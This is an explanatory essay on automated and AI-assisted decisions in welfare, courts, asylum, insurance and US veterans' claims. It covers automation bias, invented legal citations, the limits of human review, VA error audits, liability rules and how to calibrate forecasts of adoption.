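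A programmer who tested only the rules would have missed several of the errors that Groothuis found in Dutch welfare decisions, such as poor draft explanations that officials left uncorrected. The same test would have missed an error that De Liban found in Arkansas, where an assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client had no feet. The answer was literally true, but the formula counted it as a sign of good health.

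Dutch public bodies now describe their programs in the public Dutch Algorithm Register. One entry, *Process Knowledge Support*, covers a rule-based program that has helped staff with benefit applications since 2004. It states that an employee always makes the final decision, and its impact assessment field is blank. The entry for a similar program states that no risks are expected from the decision tree and that an employee always checks the application. Staff also made the final decisions in Groothuis's sample, and those decisions still contained errors.

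Some of these errors may come from automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

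Students in a simulator have little at stake, but studies of clinicians have found similar results. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined the results of several experiments and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Officials may defer just as much to advice from people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal involving an algorithm and false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms. But officials who trust a program only as much as they trust a colleague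 will still approve many of its mistakes.

Experience and explanations help people notice errors somewhat. In *The Effect of Explainable AI and Decision-Makers’ Experience on AI-supported Decision-Making*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues had people make government decisions with no algorithm, with written rules, or with machine learning. Some of the algorithms' suggestions were wrong. The algorithms improved decisions overall, and experienced participants caught more of the wrong suggestions, but not all of them.

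### When a wrong answer looks right

Users are more likely to catch a mistake that looks strange, and rule-based programs often make such mistakes when given something their rules do not cover. The nationality program's needless question about foundlings was easy to notice, and the program would have given no answer to a question about tenancy. An odd question or a refusal at least suggests to the user that something is wrong.

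This is only a tendency. Robodebt's rule did not fit people with irregular pay, but its letters to them looked the same as its letters to everyone else. Anyone who had the payslips could still easily see the error, and because it was the same in every case, a few payslips would have been enough to show that the rule was wrong.

A language model, by contrast, can answer fluently even when its training did not include the facts. Legal citations, for example, follow a regular form (two names, a volume, a series of reports, a page, a court and a year), so a model that has seen thousands of them can produce a convincing one for a case that never happened, along with a quotation from the judgment.

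The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited several fake cases ChatGPT had generated. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and neither could the judge. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm US$5,000.

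Such cases became common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that were not in the cases it cited. Wingate's order named people who had no part in the lawsuit and misquoted the state law in dispute. In October both judges told Senator Charles Grassley that a staff member had used AI for the draft, ChatGPT in Neals's court and Perplexity in Wingate's. Both drafts had gone out before the court's usual checks.

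A count of this kind measures how many errors courts caught, and courts are unusually good at catching invented citations. An opposing lawyer is paid to look for weaknesses, and a one-minute search shows whether a cited case exists. A real case that does not support the argument takes longer to spot, because somebody has to read it. A person whose benefit claim fails because of a fluent but mistaken summary usually has no lawyer to check it.

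Older error rates, measured on models that are now obsolete, show how quickly the problem has changed. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, found that models from 2023 gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of specific questions about federal court cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial research tools that searched a legal database before answering, and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Some suppliers had advertised these tools as free of invented citations.

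In the more recent tax experiment by Han and colleagues, about a third of the returns contained at least one mistake when GPT-6 answered directly. A tax return has many lines, so the error rate per line must have been much lower. But a wrong amount in a completed return looks just like a right one, and a quick search won't reveal it.

### Is a human reviewer enough?

Governments and companies often answer such worries by promising that a person will review the output. Michigan's record helps test this promise because employees took part in some of its fraud findings. In August 2017, the state's unemployment agency reported that it had reviewed 62,784 findings. Of those the program had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which an employee had taken some part.

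Human involvement seems to have prevented many false accusations, though the employees may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, a process is not safe when nearly half of its fraud findings are false. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also warned that promising oversight can make it easier for governments to adopt a bad program.

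Trials with language models suggest that professionals also miss errors even when they know to expect them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to judge its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73%, and the others about 85%.

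The trial had no group of doctors working without suggestions, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that training did not protect them from the planted errors. The errors were more frequent than would be expected from a good model, so the trial may overstate the harm in practice, but if errors are rare, doctors may become less alert to them.

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had 127 law students do legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. Both tools made the students much faster. Their work contained more invented material with o1-preview than without AI, even though they could check it before handing it in. With Vincent AI, it contained about as little as without AI. Giving the students real sources seems to have prevented more invented material than relying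 on them to check, though results from students are weak evidence of how carefully a partner in a law firm would read.

These trials and the government cases suggest that a reviewer needs time, among other things, to catch mistakes. The New Jersey and Mississippi courts each had a checking procedure but issued their decisions before anyone had followed it. A benefits officer with two minutes per file can confirm that the form is complete, but can't read the medical evidence.

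Reviewers also need information from outside the program. The lawyer in *Mata* checked a case ChatGPT had supplied by asking ChatGPT, whereas the airline's lawyers used a database. A payslip exposed a Robodebt error at once, but an official looking only at the program's screen would have seen that the average it had calculated was higher than the reported income.

A reviewer who finds a mistake must also be free to act on it. Before 2016, Arkansas's nurses had wide freedom to set hours, but they had lost it by the time clients asked them to explain the cuts. Fries says he had advised the state to let people adjust the results. In Idaho, a formula for disability support cut some people's funds by as much as 42%, and the state at first refused to disclose it because it was a trade secret. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, said the officials who heard their appeals felt they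 had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

An appeal can provide more time, new evidence and an independent reviewer, but only if people use it. Australian veterans could appeal for free, and many won. People who received Robodebt letters could also appeal, but tribunals ruled on only a tiny share of the false debts. Many recipients were poor or ill, and most presumably believed the government had calculated their debts correctly. In Arkansas, 196 people appealed their cuts at one stage and only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. Some of the others may have had errors in their scores that neither they nor the person hearing the appeal could see.

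Even a successful appeal corrects only one decision unless someone uses it to correct the program. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the department set up a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and make the rules available to independent experts. It suggested that a public body monitor and audit such programs.

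The government accepted 49 of the 57 recommendations in full and seven in principle. Carney said in 2023 that this would "guarantee" that another Robodebt could not occur. By 2026, however, he thought the reforms had restored adequate ways for individuals to get their own cases corrected, but had neglected measures to prevent or respond to harm that a program does to everyone at once.

Appeals will always be a weak way to find that kind of harm, because they depend on the people with the least money and information. An office can look for it directly by taking a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody has challenged, and having someone decide each case again from the original evidence without seeing the program's answer. Groothuis needed only 200 decisions to get a reasonable idea of how well the Dutch housing program worked. If the Australian department had collected payslips from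 200 people in Robodebt's pilot, it would almost certainly have found that averaging did not work. But the department had already received legal advice against averaging and later ignored hundreds of tribunal rulings, so whoever ran the sample would have needed the power to publish the results or stop the program.

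## Where do language models take part in high-stakes decisions now?

In late 2026, judges, officials and doctors mostly use language models to find, summarise or draft something, and then make the decision themselves. Some programs decide cases without anyone's approval, but the best-documented ones apply fixed rules that people wrote. Governments and companies often call both kinds "AI", which makes it easy to overestimate the role of language models in these decisions.

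### Judges and their staff

In the lightest kind of use, a professional consults a model without having to tell anyone. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges and received 112 replies in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They preferred the AI features of legal research services such as Westlaw to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%.

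Only six appeals judges replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used such a tool, only about 14% of the sample would be users. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who replied.

Rules differ from one judge's office to the next. About a third of the judges let their staff use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 17.6% discouraged it without banning it. Another 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half said court administrators had offered them no training.

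Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University and her co-authors interviewed 13 state and federal judges. According to WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority*, some used models to summarise long documents, organise case materials and prepare questions for oral argument. All of them insisted that a person must remain responsible for the decision, and some found that checking a model's output took up the time the model had saved. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these practices and views are, and judges have an obvious reason to sound careful when talking to a researcher.

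Some uses are closer to the decision itself. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes judges exploring models for jury instructions and procedural histories, and a Florida magistrate judge who used one to research a question during a hearing. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, sometimes has a model draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. A judge who reads the draft before deciding is more exposed to automation bias. The survey measured how often judges use these tools, but not whether their decisions got better or worse.

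### Summaries for asylum officials

Britain's Home Office has tested two tools that use language models to help asylum caseworkers, who still make the decisions. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other searches guidance on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the first saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the second an average of 37 minutes per search. But the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

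An asylum decision often depends on whether the applicant's account is consistent. A summary that leaves out the applicant's explanation for a changed date can make a truthful account look false. Measurements of the time summaries save don't detect such errors.

Other immigration offices use older methods. Since 2018, Canada has sorted some visitor visa applications with statistical models it built from past decisions. It can use the models to find a routine applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application.

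### An arbitrator that proposes the award

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private dispute resolution, introduced a program that recommends the outcome of a case. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) limits it to construction disputes with two parties and no hearing. A case runs like this:

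1. Both parties agree to use the program and submit their documents.
2. The program summarises each side's position, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. It identifies the issues, analyses them and proposes a result.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the proposal, revises it if necessary, and issues the award.

The association trained the program on its own past construction awards and on expert-labelled examples. The program almost certainly contains a language model, since it reads free-form submissions and writes a narrative of the case.

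The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. These figures were presumably projections, because the program had issued no awards by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One reason for the lack of awards was that both sides have to consent. Once a dispute has started, a party that benefits from delay or hopes for a sympathetic human arbitrator has good reason to refuse.

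The human arbitrator's review must also be genuine. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award for overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance when the award contains no obvious fabrication.

### Health insurance approvals

American health insurers use software to help decide whether to pay for treatment, but much of the software that patients have challenged is not a language model. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a program called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis was on a list that Cigna accepted for the test or treatment, which a very simple rule-based program can do. Doctors signed the refusals, but they could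 not have read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna replied that the review came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

In the same year, families sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The families say UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care too soon. UnitedHealth says it does not use the program to make coverage decisions.

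In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain procedures. A clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, which gives them little reason to look for wrongful refusals. The trial's rules refer to AI and machine learning in general, so they do not show whether a language model took part in a given case.

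### Veterans' claims in the United States

The United States Department of Veterans Affairs, or VA, offers much better evidence because outside auditors keep examining its work. It processed a record three million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year. For disability claims, its main tool is Automated Decision Support. Slides hosted by SOCOM, the American special operations command, and officials' statements to Congress describe roughly these steps:

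1. Software reads the claim, including handwriting, and classifies the medical condition.
2. It checks whether the condition and the veteran's claim history suit automation. If they do not, the claim goes to an employee.
3. It gathers evidence. For a Navy veteran, it may check whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can lead the law to presume that service caused the illness.
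4. It shows which requirements the evidence satisfies, or orders or drafts a medical examination.
5. An employee decides the claim.

VA says the tool uses machine learning to retrieve information, and Nextgov reports that it also fills in parts of draft memos (*VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing*, 2026). Neither function amounts to a language model recommending a rating. In July 2026, the chief scientist of Congress's audit office testified that VA was still exploring generative AI for claims (Thomas, *VA Disability Benefits*, 2026). The tasks VA was considering included "preliminary adjudication", which would be a much larger step.

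Some VA staff may already use chatbots on their own initiative. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that Representative Maxine Dexter gave Congress a claim document that cited Google on whether a veteran could work, followed by text that looked AI-generated to her. One document is weak evidence, but unofficial use would not appear in VA's inventory of 367 AI uses.

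#### The 27% finding

The blood pressure program that VA's inspector general criticised in 2023 was a prototype of this automation. It handled claims from veterans who wanted a higher rating for high blood pressure. Employees were supposed to check the full records as well as the program's summary sheets. The project completed 183 claims between December 2021 and September 2022. The inspector general's team reviewed 60 of them and found wrong decisions in 16, or 27%.

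The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), the original source of the figure, attributes the wrong decisions mainly to guidance that the project gave its employees, so better software would not have prevented most of them. The guidance differed from VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's usual blood pressure, and on when the records were good enough to decide without a medical examination. The news article *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* instead attributes the wrong decisions to faults in the summary sheets. Many of the sheets left out readings or medicines, gave wrong readings, or failed to mention that a reading came from an emergency room, where distress can raise blood pressure.

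VA's own checks had missed the problems. An internal review reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets that the VA Office of Inspector General had found deficient, and a contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined. VA's ordinary quality programme had checked three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. VA fairly objected that the technology was still under development at the time. The inspector general's office closed the last of its four recommendations in December 2025.

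#### The figures given to Congress

In spring 2026 Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, reported much better results to Congress. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports 93.95% accuracy over twelve months, the highest in two years. The average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81.

The accuracy figure counts medical conditions, which VA calls "issues". *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the example of a veteran who claims for five conditions. If VA gets one wrong, the claim scores 80% by issue, but it normally scores zero under VA's older measure, which counts whole claims. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that VA's accuracy by claim was only 83.31%. The two rates are compatible, because if VA has an independent 94% chance of getting each of three conditions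 right, it will get all three right about 83% of the time.

VA prefers the rate by issue because it shows where staff go wrong, which makes it useful for training. A veteran waiting for a payment probably cares more about whether the whole claim is right.

It is tempting to set the 27% error rate of 2022 against the 6% of 2026 and conclude that the automation improved enormously, but the two figures measure different things:

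| | 27% wrong | 93.95% right |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Higher ratings for high blood pressure, all in the prototype | Disability claims of all kinds, with or without automation |
| Unit | Claims for a single condition | Conditions, often several to a claim |
| Reviewer | Inspector general | VA's own quality staff |
| Sample | 60 of 183 claims | A national sample of completed claims |
| Period | December 2021 to September 2022 | Twelve months to early 2026 |

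The reviewers may also have applied different standards. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020) criticised VA's quality programme. Neither figure shows the automation's effect, because neither compares similar claims with and without it.

The average time to process a claim fell from 141 days to 81, a large drop that matters to veterans, but how much of it the software caused is also unknown. The average covers all claims, so it can fall because fewer claims arrive, staff work overtime, or offices take the easy claims first. In 2022 a technology official told the inspector general that VA could not yet tell how automation had affected processing times, and that any gain might have come from giving the automated claims priority.

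According to FedScoop, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. If so, faster decisions could mean that the software saves a lot of work, or that the remaining employees check less of its work. A former claims rater told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support was "really hit or miss". Employees are not a reliable safeguard either. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that they made at least one error in 34% of 27,100 cases about reducing a veteran's payments. That figure can't serve as a baseline for the blood pressure claims, which are a different kind of case.

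### Decisions that nobody approves

Devlin told Congress that automation "will not make any decisions" on disability claims. Another VA program, which makes monthly payments to the families of veterans who died because of their service, can handle a claim from start to finish without a person.

VA's program for automating decisions on service-connected death claims dates from May 2020. It extracts data from death certificates and application forms, decides claims using rules written by VA's pension staff rather than a language model, and sends the family the decision. It can grant claims but not deny them, and passes any it cannot grant to an employee. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the program granted about 8,100 claims in the year from September 2023, and that at least 8,000 of the decisions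 or letters had a legal or procedural defect.

The evidence supported most of the grants, and some of the defects were minor. About 6,500 decisions had an internal summary with items in the wrong order, and nearly all lacked a long explanation that employees often left out too and that VA has since stopped requiring. Other defects were more serious. At least 7,000 decisions did not state which facts VA had accepted in the family's favour, although the law requires this and such findings bind VA in later disputes.

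At least 2% of the grants led to improper payments, worth at least US$2.7 million. Task & Purpose described one case in which the program wrongly approved US$22,692 two days after a request from the family of a veteran who had died of heart disease. The inspector general did not test a matching sample of employees' decisions, though employees may well make costly errors more often than the program does.

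In April 2020, a month before the program went into use, an analyst had reported one of the defects, which was that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and the defect was still there in late 2025. The program kept passing VA's checklist for automated decisions because the checklist covered whether the program had followed its rules and reached the right result, but not whether the letter met the legal requirements.

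In a 2022 law, Congress had also set principles for VA's plan to modernise its systems, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA submitted a plan that did not mention that this program already ran end-to-end.

A related program for burial costs did refuse claims. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* estimates that 83% of the claims the program completed between January 2023 and March 2024 contained an error. The program processed 90% of burial allowances and 95% of allowances for a grave correctly, but mishandled 79% of claims for transporting the body. It denied some of these when it should have passed them to an employee. VA's manual contradicted itself on transport costs, and the program lacked adequate rules for them. VA underpaid about 2,000 families by a total of US$1.9 million. It had corrected the manual and the program by September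 2025.

Utah has gone further than most places in letting software make medical decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot by the company Nolla Health that began on 5 October. Its AI can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

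The pilot starts as decision support and becomes delegated decision-making in stages. The schedule is based on the number of patients, so how well it works as a safeguard depends on what Utah does if the doctors often disagree with the program. A rule-based program could also choose from a short list, so the term "AI" doesn't establish whether a language model picks the treatment. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewals are usually safer than first prescriptions because a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

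### Liability, licences and the billable hour

Susskind and Leith both counted uncertainty about liability among the obstacles to legal expert systems. Courts and tribunals have since given some answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. When American lawyers filed citations that language models had invented, judges fined the lawyers, not the companies that made the models.

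In both cases, the organisation or professional that used the program paid. Selling a draft for someone else to sign is therefore much safer than selling a decision, which probably helps explain why so many products keep a human signature at the end even when the signer adds little.

New European Union rules on defective products cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. They apply to injury, property damage and data loss, but not to purely financial loss. A patient harmed by faulty prescribing software might have a claim under them, but someone who wrongly lost a benefit would have to rely on other law.

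A second obstacle is the rule in every American state that only licensed lawyers may practise law. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. The Texas legislature then changed the law to allow such programs if they carry a clear warning that they do not replace a lawyer. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that the seller of a web-based bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence. The seller's website had advertised the program as an "expert system" that knew the law, and it determined where to put the customer's information and which legal exemptions to claim.

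Rules against practising law without a licence still matter. In March 2026 an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had broken them by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Consumer protection law also limits what sellers can promise. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay US$193,000. The company had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's.

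Neither kind of rule stops a company from selling the same model to a law firm, where a licensed lawyer takes responsibility for the advice. But firms that charge by the hour have a weaker reason to buy it. If a lawyer charges US$400 an hour and a model cuts the work on a memo from ten hours to four, the bill falls from US$4,000 to US$1,600. The firm gains only if it can fill the other six hours with paid work or charge a fixed fee. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. It also says they generally may not charge a client for learning to use a tool they will use for other clients too, which is the same obstacle Van der Wees and Huysman described in the Netherlands thirty years earlier. Companies' own legal departments and government offices don't bill by the hour, so they keep the savings.

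Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an algorithm decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used for public benefits, asylum and courts as high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. Systems that do only narrow preparatory work can be exempt from these duties, so a tool that summarises files may face lighter rules than one that recommends a result.

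The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The Parliament and the member states' governments then supported moving the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, asylum and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Do these uses meet the old conditions?

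The table shows whether each of the main current uses meets the conditions that the lasting rule-based systems shared: many similar cases, a written policy, and an institution that can require people to use the system. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Use | Type of program | Who approves the result | Known scale | Conditions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' research and drafts | Language models | The judge | Over 60% of 112 judges had tried them | Similar cases, power to require use |
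| British asylum summaries | Language models | A caseworker | Trials | Written rules for judging credibility |
| AI arbitrator | Almost certainly a language model | A human arbitrator | No awards by March 2026 | Written policy, power to require use |
| VA disability claims | Machine learning and rules | An employee | Part of a very large caseload | None |
| VA survivors' payments | Rules | Nobody | 8,100 grants in a year | None |
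| VA burial costs | Rules | Nobody | About 12,500 claims in 15 months | Consistent policy on transport |
| Utah acne prescriptions | Unclear | A doctor at first, then nobody beforehand | New | Power to require use |

VA's programs fit the old pattern well. The survivors' program has run since 2020 despite its defects, which is further evidence that the conditions help a program last without making its decisions sound. Most of the burial program's errors involved transport, the one benefit for which VA's written policy was inconsistent.

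The AI arbitrator can learn from many past awards, but nobody has adopted those awards as a policy, and nobody can make the parties use the arbitrator. The Canadian sentencing databases had the same two weaknesses. The association could remove the second if construction companies began writing the AI arbitrator into their standard contracts, because the parties would then consent before any dispute arose.

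More judges use language models than the old conditions would predict, given that nobody can require judges to use them and their cases vary. The most likely explanation is that one language model can help with many kinds of work. The Latent Damage System handled a single rare problem, whereas a judge can use the same research tool for contract and sentencing questions. The number of similar cases therefore matters less when a professional uses a model privately. It still matters when an office delegates decisions to a program, because the office needs many comparable cases to find out how often the program is wrong.

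## How should forecasts of adoption be calibrated?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of how far language models will spread into courts and benefit offices, but the best-known forecasts about expert systems from the 1980s turned out to be much too high.

### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Gill mentions a predicted market of $4 billion that turned out to be roughly a tenth of that size. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reprints a 1985 projection that may be the source. It forecast that the AI industry would grow from $719 million in 1985 to about $4.2 billion in 1990, but expert systems made up only $810 million of the 1990 total. Special computers for AI work accounted for nearly twice as much. If Gill meant this projection, part of the gap may come from comparing one product's sales with a forecast for a whole industry.

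INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) gave a far lower figure for 1990, $885 million, probably because INPUT, a market research firm, counted mainly software and services. Even that figure required growth of 50% a year. But INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) warned that expert systems had narrow uses and needed excessive maintenance, and that "they may not work, and you may not know it". INPUT wrote the optimistic report for marketing executives and product managers, and the sceptical one for companies that wanted to know what expert systems would cost them.

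In 1983 the London consultancy Butler Cox correctly predicted that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within five years. It was more hopeful in *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), where it told managers that a "window of opportunity" was open and reported a general expectation that European spending would grow five to ten times by 1992. Of the 104 member organisations that answered its questionnaire, 13% had a working system and 62% were piloting, experimenting with or developing one. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of them.

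Butler Cox also reported that *New Scientist* had run the headline "Expert systems: the bubble bursts" and that Brian Oakley, the head of the Alvey programme, had lowered his forecast for 1990. The doubters were right about the suppliers. Jeffcoate (1988), of the research firm Ovum, described a "terrible period" in which the four American start-ups that had led the business all made losses and cut staff. Butler Cox had listed Ovum among the firms forecasting rapid growth. These losses don't show how much European customers were spending by 1992, but most of the systems Gill traced were out of use by then.

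Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped build DENDRAL, published *The Rise of the Expert Company* with Pamela McCorduck and H. Penny Nii in 1988. They argued that companies that automated their expertise would gain a large advantage over those that did not, and described more than twenty that had done so, some with tenfold gains in productivity. A Los Angeles Times review, also titled *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), said the book left little doubt that AI was changing how some major corporations worked. That was true of some corporations, but readers can't estimate the odds of success from these cases without knowing how many companies tried. The reviewer in *Book Reviews* recommended the book to every executive in America, but complained that it had little to offer where a company's own data-processing department resisted.

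Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter on expert systems, graded his own forecasts every January. The table shows the results from *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990). All figures are Harmon's estimates of American sales of tools for building expert systems.

| | 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Result for 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe tools, units | 175 | 400 | 237 |
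| Mainframe tools, revenue | $11 million | $25 million | $22 million |
| Mid-sized tools, units | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |

Harmon's forecast for 1989 was nearly right on revenue but badly wrong on units. Assuming that 1989 would repeat 1988 would have given better estimates of both unit counts, but a much worse estimate of revenue. Harmon relied on suppliers for much of the data and admitted that past estimates had usually turned out a little high. The newsletter then predicted a good 1990 and said that the next two years "promise to be even better".

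### Late, or in another form

Susskind's forecasts for lawyers have held up better, though they are harder to grade. In *The Future of Law* (1996), he predicted that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by email. Some English lawyers thought this irresponsible because of their duty of confidentiality, but within a few years it was ordinary practice.

In the same book, Susskind predicted that over about twenty years legal service would change from advice given to one client at a time into information that many people could consult online. By 2016 plenty of legal information was online, but most lawyers still earned their living by advising clients one at a time. People have since begun to put legal questions to general chatbots, as the woman in the Nippon Life case did. This resembles what Susskind predicted, but it came late and from companies that had not set out to build legal systems.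 Judged strictly, the forecast was wrong in 2016, though a generous judge would now call it correct.

Forecasters can also back the wrong technology. In January 2016 the legal technology blog Prism Legal noted the excitement about Watson, IBM's question-answering system, but could not name one large law firm that had used it. Several firms were meanwhile building rule-based advice systems with a modern shell, though few people were predicting anything for expert systems. Demand for these systems was still modest. One firm had signed up six clients after more than fifty meetings with prospects.

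### Say what is being forecast

"Courts will adopt AI" could mean almost anything, so a forecast needs to name a stage:

- **Trial:** staff test the program on some cases, and the work would continue without it.
- **Regular use:** staff use it for a stated share of suitable cases over a stated period, such as half of them for a year.
- **Reliance:** the office has given up its old way of doing the task and could not easily return to it.
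- **Delegated decision:** nobody has to approve the output first.

Programs don't always pass through these stages in order. The American program for survivors' payments went straight to delegated decisions, while a judge may use a research tool every day for years without relying on it.

Mixing up the stages of adoption produces large errors. Three quarters of Butler Cox's members had an expert system of some kind, but only 13% had one in operation. Federal judges in the 2025 survey were far more likely to have tried an AI tool than to use one weekly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a similar example in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the gap between the two measures is why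 a forecast should specify one in advance.

Forecasters also have to specify whether they are predicting the adoption of one program or the automation of a task. Gill counted individual systems, so he would have recorded three failures if an office abandoned three programs in a row, even if it automated more of the work each time. Similarly, Dutch welfare offices ignored Tessec but later adopted the MR systems.

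### From a base rate to a probability

Suppose a benefits agency has just started regularly using a language model to summarise medical evidence, and someone wants to know whether the agency will still be using it in five years. Only the starting figure in this example comes from evidence.

1. **Choose a reference class.** The forecaster takes the commercial expert systems that Gill followed from 1987 to 1992.
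2. **Take its base rate.** About a third continued to thrive. One success for every two failures means odds of 1 to 2.
3. **Find a feature that separates survivors from failures.** The agency can require its staff to use the program. Suppose this was true of 60% of the survivors and 20% of the failures, which makes it three times as common among survivors.
4. **Multiply.** Odds of 1 to 2, times three, are 3 to 2. Three chances in five is 60%.

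Counting cases shows why multiplying works. Of 90 systems, 30 survive and 60 fail. The feature is present in 18 of the survivors and 12 of the failures, so 18 of the 30 systems with it survive, or 60%. Of the 60 systems without it, 12 survive, or 20%. A forecaster who raises the estimate when the feature is present must therefore lower it when the feature is missing.

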